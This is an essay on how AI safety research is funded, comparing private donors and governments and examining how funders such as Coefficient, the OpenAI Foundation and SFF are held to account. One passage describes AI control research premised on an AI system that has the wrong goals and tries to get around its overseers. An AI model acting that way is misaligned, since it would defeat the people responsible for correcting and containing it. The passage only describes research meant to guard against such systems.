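Someone who needs $50,000 to try an idea in AI safety can turn to many independent funders. BlueDot decides on small grants in about five days, and SFF has around 40 people who can each approve early grants from budgets of $400,000 or more. Manifund's regrantors and the GTR fund are other options. A mistaken rejection by any one of them does little harm, because the applicant can try another.

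Large organisations have far fewer funders to turn to. After Coefficient, the biggest listed funders are the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, which expect to give $650m between them this year. On 1 November none of them had a general application process for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation had no way to apply, Longview had no open calls, Astralis didn't take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic ignored most of those it received. A group that Coefficient drops must therefore hope that one of these funders approaches it.

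Redwood Research receives more than $35m a year from Coefficient, more than Tallinn gave through SFF's main round. Longview might be able to replace that money if its donors agreed. The OpenAI Foundation could afford to replace it. But Redwood has just investigated OpenAI's agents, and readers would trust its next investigation less if OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder were paying for it.

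## Whether private donors find what governments miss

Relying on so few donors would be easier to accept if they regularly found good work that nobody else would pay for. According to Reich's discovery argument, they will, because foundations can back long, risky experiments without pleasing voters or customers. A donor has found something governments missed only if the work would otherwise have come much later or not at all. A list of famous grants can't show this, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the donor.

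### Freedom to fail

Biomedical research comes closest to a fair comparison of private and public funders, because both support similar scientists but on different terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit that businessman Howard Hughes founded in 1953, appoints leading biologists at American universities as investigators. Most of their colleagues depend on funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

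| | Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, with a lenient first review | Three to five years |
| What it supports | A scientist, who may change direction | A project described in advance |
| After a bad review | Money tapers off over two years | Money stops |

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They chose prize winners because Hughes picks people who are already doing unusually well, so a comparison with ordinary NIH grantees would have been unfair. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of a Hughes appointment, and gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like Hughes investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed over time.

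Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Their papers used more new keywords, which suggests that they had moved into unfamiliar topics.

This is good evidence that the Hughes appointments encouraged scientists to take useful risks, though the weighting doesn't rule out every other explanation. The selection committee may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, and an appointment brings money and prestige, which attract citations by themselves.

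It is much weaker evidence for private ownership. The terms of their support set the Hughes scientists apart, and a government can offer the same terms. NIH has done so since 2004 through its Pioneer Award, which supports a scientist for five years without tying them to a detailed plan. But NIH usually makes fewer than twenty of these awards a year. Reich could reply that this supports his argument, because an agency that has to defend its failures to Congress will copy Hughes only on a small scale.

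Public agencies also differ widely from one another. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured how badly language models predicted the text of more than two million new papers. The harder a paper was to predict, the more likely it was to have had funding from DARPA and the less likely it was to have had funding from NIH, both government agencies. The contrast may partly reflect their subjects, since medical papers could simply be more predictable. Surprising papers were also over-represented among both the most dismissed and the most celebrated work. Still, DARPA's example suggests that public funders can take risks too.

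Neither kind of AI safety funding comes on terms much like those at Hughes. AI Forge offers $750,000 to $3m or more for projects of up to a year (Marge, 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). In its 2025 call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected single projects to last six months to two years. Both funders think AI is moving too fast for long plans, and they may be right. But a scientist with one year of funding has little time to recover from a bad first idea.

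### Where science donors send their money

Donors can find what governments miss only if they look in different places. In *Mapping philanthropic support of science*, the network scientists Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2024) used American tax filings from 2010 to 2019 to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208bn, involving organisations that fund or carry out research. More than 7,000 donors gave at least $1m each over the decade, although the top 200 supplied 66% of the money.

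Institutions that received a lot from the National Science Foundation (NSF) also tended to receive a lot from donors. Two funders that shared one recipient had a 4.5% chance of sharing another, 135 times the chance expected from the overall density of grants. In 2019, 113 foundations gave to both Harvard and MIT, about 40% of MIT's foundation donors. Donors also kept supporting the same institutions. Overall, 69% of funding relationships continued into the next year, as did nearly 90% of those that had already lasted seven years.

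Donors did depart from a national pattern by giving close to home. About 35% of grants stayed in the donor's state, compared with the 5% expected if location had made no difference. This helps some small colleges that no national funder would notice, but it also favours regions where rich people live. Donors also learn little about a laboratory's ideas by living near it.

In a 2022 version of the study, Shekhtman and colleagues reported results somewhat more favorable to donors. The top 200 institutions received 80% of NIH and NSF grants but only about a third of philanthropic grants. However, philanthropic money was spread about as unequally among institutions as government money. So donors seem to reach more institutions with small grants while sending most of their money to those that are already prestigious.

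These figures can't show whether donors back unusual ideas, because they describe institutions, not projects. Only 30% to 40% of gifts to universities are for research, so the data also include gifts for dormitories and scholarships. And a donor who gives to Harvard might be funding a biologist whose proposal federal agencies have rejected.

AI safety donors look more adventurous by this measure, since much of their money goes to organisations that didn't exist ten years ago. It's harder to tell whether those organisations pursue unfamiliar ideas, because they are so new.

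### Wheat in Mexico

The Rockefeller Foundation's work on crops is among the best cases for the argument that private donors find what governments miss. In 1943 the foundation and Mexico's agriculture ministry began a joint programme to improve Mexican harvests. Norman Borlaug, a plant scientist, joined the next year and bred wheat that resisted disease. Mexico had been importing about half its wheat, but by 1956 it grew enough for its own needs. Borlaug then developed short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India planted them on a large scale in the late 1960s, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

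Governments then took over much of the cost, as Reich thinks they should when an experiment succeeds. In 1971 the World Bank, several governments and the foundations set up CGIAR, an international network of crop research centres that still exists.

But the foundation relied on public science for the crucial plant. The short stems came from Norin 10, a variety from a Japanese public research station. An American government scientist brought seeds home after the war, and another, Orville Vogel, crossed them with American wheat and sent some to Borlaug. Rockefeller contributed a decade of breeding in a country that American research agencies had largely ignored. Without the foundation, American foreign aid might have paid for something similar, since Washington began a large programme of technical assistance in 1949, but even a delay of five or ten years would have meant a great deal of hunger.

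Success stories like this one can give a donor too much credit. 80,000 Hours lists Rockefeller's support for crop research among the best grants in history. It also calls Coefficient the first major philanthropic supporter of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins. But the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had supported Baker since 2000, and in 2003 he published the protein that the Nobel committee later singled out, about fifteen years before Coefficient's first large grant to his institute. That grant may have sped up his later work, but other funders had already found him.

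### Small schools and a verdict that came too soon

The Gates Foundation's attempt to improve American high schools has a reputation as a failure. The foundation expected teenagers to do better in small schools, where teachers knew them. Bill Gates wrote in his 2009 annual letter that the foundation had made more than $2bn in grants to improve high schools, and that many of the small schools it invested in "did not improve students' achievement in any significant way". Sawchuk reported in *Bill Gates Praises Charter Models* (2009) that the programme had fallen short of its goal for college-ready graduates.

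A foundation that publicly admits a $2bn disappointment is doing part of what Reich asks, and an elected mayor would have found that harder. But the experiment was poorly designed to show whether school size made a difference. The schools differed in many other ways, and in most places nobody could tell how the same students would have done elsewhere.

New York City was an exception. Of 123 small schools that opened there between 2002 and 2008 and did not select students by ability, 105 had so many applicants that they held lotteries. This let researchers compare students who won a place by chance with students who did not. Bloom and Unterman (2014), in *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?*, used lotteries with 12,130 participants and found that the schools raised graduation rates by 9.5 percentage points without raising annual running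 costs.

The foundation had put $150m into the city's small schools but stopped funding small schools in 2008, according to Chalkbeat's *Report again finds graduation rate gains at city's small schools*. The first lottery results appeared in 2010. Economists at Duke and MIT later found benefits in a separate lottery study, and Education Next's *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent* complained that the foundation had said nothing about it. To its credit, the foundation had paid for some of the research that contradicted its conclusion about small schools.

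The New York results don't prove that Gates was wrong about the rest of the country. The city's schools may have had better leaders or more support than schools elsewhere, and the lotteries didn't measure results in Denver or Oakland. Gates had also judged the programme by whether students were ready for college, and the evidence on that remains mixed. Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools helped students* (2019) reported that lottery winners were more likely to stay in college but that the schools had no clear effect on whether they finished.

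Reich praises foundations for their patience, but here a foundation gave up on an experiment before the results were in, although no voter or shareholder forced it to. The city had to carry on without the money. A donor who answers to nobody can wait longer than a politician, but can also lose interest sooner.

### When the donors agree

Diane Ravitch, the historian who objected to coordination among education donors, doubted the small schools while Gates was still promoting them. In *Memo to Bill Gates*, she responded to a Davos speech in which he cited about 1,500 of them as evidence of his commitment. She wrote that small schools help some students and not others, and that a good curriculum, good teachers and a strong principal matter more.

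In the later *Funding Conventional Wisdom*, Ravitch accepts that foundations once worked much as Reich describes. For decades, Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller tried a variety of approaches to improving schools. Then three far richer newcomers, the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations, overshadowed them. She argues that all three support similar projects, and that they start with their own ideas and look for people to carry them out instead of responding to good ideas from others.

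Ravitch opposed the reforms those foundations favoured, and she doesn't measure how similar their grants were. But even if she is wrong about the schools, her description of how the foundations chose projects raises a problem for the discovery argument. A funder that mostly looks for people to carry out its own plans can discover whether those plans work, but not much else. Her description fits Coefficient when it proposes projects and looks for founders, as in Project Tailwind, but fits less well when it backs a plan that somebody else brought to it.

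Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme, made a related complaint about research. In a memo that the New York Times reported in February 2008, he warned that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance could stifle diversity of views among malaria scientists. The foundation had by then put about $1.2bn into malaria research. Kochi wrote that many of the leading scientists had become a "cartel" whose linked funding gave each an interest in protecting the others' work, and that he was finding it increasingly hard to get independent reviews.

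Part of the dispute concerned a plan to give infants a malaria drug at their routine vaccinations, whether or not they were ill. The foundation had paid for trials and, according to Kochi, pressed the WHO to adopt the method before the evidence was good enough. In a later analysis of the trials, the method cut cases of malaria in infants by about 30%, and in 2010 the WHO recommended it for parts of Africa where the drug still worked well.

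The foundation's favoured treatment turned out to be useful, but this doesn't answer Kochi's complaint. If most qualified reviewers depend on one funder, outsiders can't tell until much later whether the reviewers agree because of the evidence or because of the funding. However, his memo is the account of one official whose authority the foundation threatened, and it gives no figure for how many scientists kept their opinions to themselves. Without Gates, the field might have had more independent reviewers but far fewer trials, since no government had wanted to spend so much on malaria research.

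### Who paid for AI safety first

The order in which funders entered AI safety depends partly on what counts as safety. The table includes research on explaining AI decisions and on fairness, which many AI safety donors would leave out.

| Date | Who paid | What for |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, through the nonprofit Future of Life Institute | 37 research projects, about $7m in all |
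| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5.6m to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
| 2017 | DARPA | Explainable AI, a programme to help users understand AI decisions |
| 2019 | NSF and Amazon | $20m over three years for research on fairness in AI |
| 2020 | DARPA | GARD, a programme on defending AI against deliberate deception |
| 2023 | NSF and Open Philanthropy | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $10.9m in first awards |
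| November 2023 | British government | The AI Safety Institute |
| October 2024 | British institute | First grants for research on protecting society, £4m |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy | A $40m call covering 21 research areas |
| July 2025 | British government and partners | The Alignment Project |
| June 2026 | DARPA and NSF | AI Forge's list of 15 research challenges |

Donors were early to fund work on how to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. In 2015 most computer scientists considered the problem science fiction, and few officials could have defended spending public money on it. Donations were still small in 2017. 80,000 Hours puts that year's total for AI safety at about $9m, which apparently leaves out most of Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI. Governments did not fund work on the problem on a significant scale until 2023.

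Donors funded AI safety before governments did, but that doesn't show that their funding led governments to act. The British government announced the taskforce that became its AI safety institute five months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and nearly eight years after the Future of Life Institute's grants. Governments would probably have acted sooner if donors' spending had been enough to persuade them. Japan also set up an AI safety institute in early 2024, although AI safety donors had spent little there. Japan was partly following Britain, so donors may still have influenced it indirectly, but its decision suggests that ministers had their own reasons to act by then.

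Donors more plausibly affected what governments could do once they decided to act. 80,000 Hours says the new government institutes had to find hundreds of people with technical and policy experience, and that many of these people had gained it through fellowships and research programmes that donors paid for. Without them, Britain might have opened its institute in the same month but taken much longer to do anything useful. 80,000 Hours discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient, and it does not say how many staff came this way.

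Donors and governments have sometimes paid for research together, as in the 2023 NSF programme and the Alignment Project, which Schmidt Sciences helps to fund. Open Philanthropy's money made the NSF programme larger and perhaps made it possible, but it could also have let the agency spend less of its own. The programme shows that a donor can get an idea into a public agency, but not how much the agency would have done by itself.

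### Whether AI Forge came from donors' ideas

AI Forge seems at first to be the outcome Reich would want, with the state taking up research that donors had tried out. Its three subjects are interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs), control and resistance to deliberate attack. All three appear in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), published months before the Trump administration named them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

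The best evidence of donors' influence is the research on AI control. Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy largely funded, set out a programme for this research in late 2023. Earlier safety research had mostly tried to give AI systems the right goals, whereas Redwood's programme aimed to prevent disaster even if a system has the wrong goals and is trying to get around its overseers. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) defines control more broadly, as making systems reliably do what people intend, but its challenge on secure containment starts from Redwood's premise that the AI agent may be untrustworthy.

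DARPA was already funding work on the other two subjects, interpretability through Explainable AI in 2017 and deliberate attacks through GARD in 2020, so it had no need to learn about either from Open Philanthropy. DARPA attributes the 2026 list to the Action Plan, conversations with the plan's authors, and a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. It mentions no private donor. The companies employ many people who once worked on grants, so donors' ideas could have arrived with them, but nobody has traced whether they did.

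NSF also justifies AI Forge in terms a foundation might use, describing problems that matter for national security but remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. A government can evidently notice a gap in the market without a donor pointing it out, at least when the military will use the results.

### What the donors missed

Some of the field's main lines of work began outside donor-funded research. In 2013, researchers at Google and several universities showed that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a neural network misidentify it. This started the modern study of attacks on AI systems, two years before the first large round of safety grants. Research on discrimination by AI grew in universities and companies, and NSF and Amazon started a substantial programme to fund it in 2019, while the main AI safety donors mostly did not support it.

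The British institute's first outside grants also went to a neglected area. Quinn, in *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research*, describes awards of up to £200,000 for about 20 projects on how society could withstand deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks. AI safety donors had spent far more on how AI systems behave. Some might say that donors neglected these problems deliberately because they expected others to fund them, as the institute did.

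Governments also know things that donors don't. One of DARPA's challenges is to stop an AI agent from leaking information between files at different levels of secrecy. A foundation could fund such research, but its staff would rarely see the systems that need it.

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and weren't meant as a list of the most important ones. It also said it would set a high bar for three topics and advised applicants to choose something else. One was new long-shot approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, which is close to the kind of work foundations should fund under the discovery argument. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the same call that all existing approaches might fail.

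Fifteen months after that call closed, Coefficient committed $160m to Resolution, whose plan is a different kind of long shot, so it was evidently possible to clear the bar. But a university researcher who followed the 2025 call's advice would have proposed something safer.

### The missing comparison

In principle, a funder could estimate what its grants change by following the applicants it almost funded. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this with NIH grants in 2011. They compared scientists who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it, so the two groups were alike except for the grant. A standard grant, worth about $1.7m, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A likely reason is that good scientists who narrowly miss one grant find money elsewhere.

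AI safety grants could have a larger effect, because applicants have fewer other funders, or a smaller one, because AI companies will hire many of the people whom donors turn away. 80,000 Hours quotes Catherine Brewer, who makes grants at Coefficient, on two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Coefficient gave them money to start a new organisation, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them, since "they both had other offers". Her account is good evidence that the organisation needed the grant, but it doesn't cover what the two would have done in those other jobs, which might also have been safety research.

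Coefficient could get a better answer by tracking the applicants it rejects. A single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours, and some of them must fall very close to the funding cutoff. If Coefficient recorded its assessments and checked on the narrowly rejected applicants two years later, it could learn how many projects had been abandoned, had found another funder or had continued inside a company. The results would cover only borderline projects, but they would be far more informative than another list of successes.

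That method won't work for a grant as unusual as the one to Resolution, because there is probably no similar group that narrowly missed getting $160m. Coefficient could still ask Resolution's founders what they would have done with a tenth of the money, but they have a strong incentive to say they would have done much less.

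## What could hold donors to account without elections

Coefficient could follow its rejected applicants for two years and publish the results, but nobody outside can make it do so. Voters can at least remove a government that hides its failures. Ways of holding donors to account without elections are weaker, and they differ in who can see a decision, who can contest it, and who can stop or reverse it. Once Resolution announced its grant, anyone could see it and complain, but only Coefficient and its donors could have stopped it. Coefficient can still hold Resolution to account by withholding the $52m that depends on hiring and computing needs, but nobody has similar power over Coefficient.

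### What American law asks of a foundation

Congress wrote most of the rules for private foundations in 1969, after years of complaints that rich families used foundations to avoid tax and keep control of their companies. The Ford Foundation had also angered members of Congress by paying for voter registration in Cleveland and giving grants to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy. A Senate committee wanted to end each foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate refused.

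The law that passed, with later changes, has five main parts:

- **Payout.** A foundation that distributes less than 5% of its assets a year owes a tax of 30% on the shortfall.
- **Self-dealing.** It may not trade with its main donors or their families, even at a fair price, with a few exceptions such as reasonable pay for work.
- **Business holdings.** Together with its insiders, it may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares.
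- **Politics.** It may not support candidates, and it owes a tax on money it spends on lobbying.
- **Disclosure.** Its annual tax return lists every grant, and anyone may read it.

Disclosure is slow. With the usual extension, a foundation that made a grant in July 2026 can wait until November 2027 to file the return that lists it. Contesting a grant is even harder than finding out about it. The Internal Revenue Service can fine a foundation, and a state attorney general can take its trustees to court, but a rejected applicant or a worried citizen usually has no right to sue.

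These rules keep donors from using a foundation for private gain. They barely limit what it funds, since a foundation could spend everything on one eccentric theory of AI without breaking any of them. But they let elected representatives set the terms on which foundations exist, which partly answers the democratic objection. The burden on foundations is mostly paperwork. For example, the tax agency must approve a foundation's procedures before it gives study grants to individuals, a rule prompted by the grants to the Kennedy aides.

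A donor can avoid all five rules by giving through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC has no minimum payout, files no public list of grants and may lobby. Its owner gets a tax deduction only when money reaches a charity, so taxpayers have a smaller stake in money still held by the LLC.

### Two funds with AI companies behind them

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it operates, can go to court if it misuses charitable assets. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business, and in May 2025 it dropped the plan after talks with both offices. That October they allowed a different restructuring on the condition that the foundation keep the power to appoint the company's board, that the foundation's safety committee be able to halt the release of a model, and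 that OpenAI notify both offices before it makes major changes to its governance.

This is the strongest example of outsiders stopping a decision about AI philanthropy. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters in two states have indirect influence over the foundation. But an attorney general protects the charity's stated purpose and can't order it to spend more on alignment and less on curing diseases. The officials also have reasons to sue OpenAI that are unrelated to its giving. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) mentions eight states that sued the company under consumer protection law in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

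The foundation also avoids some of the 1969 rules, because OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity. As a private foundation, it would have to pay out 5% a year, which on its $140bn of OpenAI equity would be $7bn, seven times what it approved in grants between April and early December 2026. Its 26% stake would also exceed the limit on business holdings. Congress set looser rules for public charities because they normally depend on many donors, who can stop giving if they disapprove, whereas the OpenAI Foundation depends on the value of one company.

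Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund would have even fewer outside checks. Through its LLC, Anthropic could pay groups of people directly and make large gifts to nonprofits. This could be useful if many workers lost their jobs quickly. But the self-dealing rule would not apply either, so the LLC could buy Claude subscriptions from Anthropic for a charity, which a private foundation funded by Anthropic could not do.

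A week after Anthropic announced the proposed fund, its recipients and governance were still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Stockholders must approve the first 5% of shares, and the board decides on later additions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, has the right to elect most of that board. The board picked the first five trustees, and trustees now choose their successors. A large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust.

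The trustees may well restrain a board that wants to use the fund to promote the company, but they don't answer to the public. Stockholders have power over the board, and since the company was listed, anyone who can afford a share can become one. But those with more shares get more votes, and stockholders are most likely to complain that the company gives away too much.

| | Private foundation, such as Good Ventures | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's planned fund |
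|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | 5% of assets a year | None | None |
| Public list of grants | In its tax return | In its tax return | Not required |
| Lobbying | Taxed | Allowed within limits | Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for it |
| Supporting candidates | Forbidden | Forbidden | Covered by the same promise |
| Who supervises its giving | Tax agency and attorneys general | Tax agency and attorneys general | No charity regulator |
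| Who controls it | Trustees, at first of the donor's choosing | Its own board | Anthropic's board |

The fund could close much of this gap voluntarily by publishing every grant within a month, accepting a minimum payout and giving outsiders some seats on a grants committee. These steps would slow it down only a little. But they wouldn't be binding if Anthropic can change the fund's rules whenever it likes.

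### Where giving becomes political spending

A foundation may pay for research on AI risk and for a balanced report that recommends a new law. If it pays someone to ask senators to vote for that law, it owes the tax on lobbying. If it pays for adverts that tell people to vote for a senator, it can lose its tax exemption. Donors who want to influence elections therefore have to use money they can't deduct.

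Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported for Axios that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48m on Democratic and Republican races ahead of the November 2026 elections. Researchers at OpenAI and Redwood were among the donors. One group, Guardrails Alliance, raised $11.7m across a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates, and it must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may do some political work and can usually keep its donors' names private.

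Reich's complaint about the tax subsidy doesn't apply to this spending, but the complaint about unequal influence applies to it more strongly than to any research grant. The donors' best defence is that they are opposing richer interests. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology investors. He feared a repeat of 2024, when cryptocurrency money had an outsized influence on candidates' positions.

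That defence depends on how much the other side spends. Leading the Future started with more than $100m, as Hashim and Irwin report, and still had more than $31m in the middle of 2026, but by October it had gone a whole quarter without a new donation. If the industry's political money keeps shrinking while the safety donors' money grows, the safety donors will no longer be able to call themselves a counterweight.

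OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25m to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. They had no formal say over his money, but his company needed them. Employees, grantees and scientists whom a donor can't easily replace may have more power than the public to reverse a decision, though they will use it for causes they care about.

Voters can also check campaign donors in a way they cannot check other donors, by rejecting the candidates those donors support. Voters are less able to judge gifts that fall just short of electioneering, such as Anthropic's donation to Public First Action, an advocacy group that favours transparency rules for AI companies and export controls on chips. Anthropic said the group would work with both parties, and later described the donation as a way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

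Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the money could not help candidates, though many people had assumed it could. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, politicians who favoured regulation could believe that a rich ally would help defend their seats, so the money may have influenced them without paying for any campaign adverts.

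Anthropic's promise about the Public Benefit Fund would not prevent another such gift, because it covers only the Anthropic shares the fund holds. The company can still pay for advocacy out of its revenue.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Donors can also tie their own hands a little by letting other people evaluate grants. The most elaborate procedure in AI safety is the "S-process" of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes how it works:

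1. Each recommender estimates how much good every additional dollar would do for each applicant. The first dollars usually do the most.
2. Software gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, it assigns some money to whichever applicant that recommender now values most, taking into account what the applicant has already received.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates, and the software runs again.
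4. The donors make similar estimates about the recommenders, which determine how much money follows each one's judgement.
5. The donors adjust the final sums.

Suppose two recommenders, Mira and Noel, have $600,000 to divide among three applicants. The numbers are each recommender's estimates of how much good the first, second and third $100,000 would do.

| Applicant | Mira | Noel |
|---|---|---|
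| Testing laboratory | 10, 7, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Training course | 6, 5, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Theory group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 6 |

Mira goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, then Noel gives $100,000 to the theory group. Mira values a second payment to the laboratory at 7 and a payment to the course at 6, so she gives the laboratory another $100,000. Noel gives another $100,000 to the theory group. Mira values a third payment to the laboratory at only 4, so she gives her last $100,000 to the course, and Noel gives the final $100,000 to the theory group. The theory group receives $300,000 in total, although Mira thinks it is worthless, while the laboratory receives $200,000 and the course $100,000.

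If the software averaged their numbers instead, the laboratory would get $300,000 and the theory group $200,000. If both had to approve every grant, the theory group would get nothing. And if the donor trusted Mira more and gave her four turns to Noel's two, each applicant would get $200,000.

So one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded, as in the polyarchies that Sah and Stiglitz studied. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.607m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. Three recommenders in a track concerned with freedom gave $1.561m of this, and the six in the main track gave $46,000. SFF also adds a simulated recommender that averages everyone's estimates, which shifts some money back towards projects with wide support. The simulated recommender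 allocated $3.6m of the $34.3m in 2025.

Outsiders can see much of this. SFF publishes the sums by track, names most recommenders, and marks a grant with an asterisk for each recommender who wants to publicly disown it. Other donors also have a small power to stop grants, because about $9.7m of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if someone else gives too.

Tallinn, however, can overrule the S-process's recommendations. In 2023 it recommended $223,000 for a research group at MIT, but he had already decided by himself to give the group $1m. SFF says that its donors may fund things the process didn't endorse. The process probably leads to better decisions than Tallinn would make alone, because it exposes him to disagreement, but it doesn't answer the democratic objection, since he can choose to ignore that disagreement.

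### What went wrong in 2026

Applications for the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) closed on 22 April, and the recommendations came out on 30 September, more than five months later. The round was about twice as large as SFF had expected. SFF had planned $10m to $20m for the main track and $2m to $4m for each of two specialised tracks. The main track allocated $13.5m, while the freedom track, one of the specialised tracks, allocated $31.2m, almost half the total. Applicants could not have known from the estimates that the few recommenders in that track would allocate the most money.

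There was also a dispute about who could block a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, asked its panel of nine outside organisations about the most disputed proposals. Early messages to the recommenders described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* now calls this a mistake, for which the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility. The panel only gave opinions, and the company used them to decide which grants to carry out and which to object to.

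Some grants that recommenders had backed therefore never went through the company. In a statement quoted by Manifund, Ashkie acknowledged that the process "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays. Consulting outsiders about risky grants is what Bostrom and colleagues recommend to counter the unilateralist's curse. But a check works badly when the people it restrains don't know who exercises it, and here the company and the donors kept the final decision.

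One of that year's recommenders wrote in an essay, *SFF is very suboptimal*, that the process is slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender still judged the results moderately good, probably worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. This is one insider's guess, but it is more candid than what most foundations' staff say in public.

In October, SFF's donors declined to finish paying a grant for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose public statements SFF found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The reversal was public, and SFF gave a reason, which is more than most rejected applicants get. It also shows that the donors hold the power to reverse a grant. Private donors may refuse to support people whose statements they dislike, whereas the First Amendment would limit an American public agency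 that tried to do the same. Researchers who depend on such donors therefore have a reason to be careful about what they say in public, including about the donors.

### Regrantors, lists and scoring sheets

Regranting gives up some control in exchange for speed. On Manifund, the proposal, the regrantor's decision and any comments are public, and a grant can go through in days. Anyone can object, but usually only before the money is paid out. SFF's fast early grants work similarly, and their combined budget has grown from $4m to about $20m. They matter beyond their size because recipients are guaranteed a place in the next full round. According to Manifund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received an early grant.

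Lightcone Commons also lets some people make immediate grants and has published the results of its first round. But it attracts donors by promising that they keep full control, commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. This may be the only way to recruit them, but it means that neither applicants nor evaluators can hold a donor to anything. All these arrangements add independent judgement, but they don't give the public a say, because donors choose the regrantors and the platforms.

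Published lists of grants let outsiders check a funder, but only if the lists are complete. Coefficient's public database omits three grants, to Redwood Research, the mathematicians' institute and Resolution. Together they come to about as much as all 75 grants from 2026 that Manifund found on the page of Coefficient's main AI fund, which total $240.6m, so someone who relied on that page would have missed about half the money. Entries also change. The 2025 total for another Coefficient fund fell from $97m to $85m within two weeks, apparently because grants had moved to another year or category.

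Some delay in disclosing a grant is reasonable, for instance when the grantee works on security or has not yet told its staff. Coefficient could publish a complete list of its grants with a six-month delay and lose almost no speed or expertise. The list would show outsiders its priorities but give them no power to change them.

Some applicants complain instead that the major AI safety funders judge most policy proposals without written scoring criteria. Public programmes often have them. Homelessness services in some American counties compete for money on a published scale. A rehousing programme might earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. An applicant who loses can see why and dispute the score.

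A scoring scale for grants is harder to write for AI safety than for fields where results are easier to measure. Points for citations or meetings with officials would reward applicants who collect the most of them, even if their work does little for safety. Funders therefore have good reason not to follow a score mechanically, but they can still write down their criteria. A funder could list what it values, weight each item and let staff depart from the score if they explain why. Each decision would take longer, and unusual projects might suffer because they don't fit the criteria well. But applicants would gain a way to contest decisions, and the funder might notice when its staff favour people who think as they do. This would improve decisions, but it would not answer the democratic objection, because the donor would still choose the criteria.

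### Fifty people and €25m

Donors can also let other people set the priorities. In January 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress to a chemical and pharmaceutical fortune, announced that fifty strangers would give away €25m of her inheritance. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents of Austria aged 16 or over. From those who replied, a research institute selected a group that resembled the population in traits such as age, income and education.

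The council met over six weekends in Salzburg between March and June. Experts briefed the members, who each received €1,200 a weekend. Engelhorn had no veto. The money could not go to political parties, profit-making businesses or the members themselves, and it would have returned to her if they had failed to reach a widely supported decision. The members divided the money among 77 organisations, in sums from €40,000 to €1.6m. The largest sum went to a nature conservation group, and many of the others went to groups concerned with poverty, housing or inequality.

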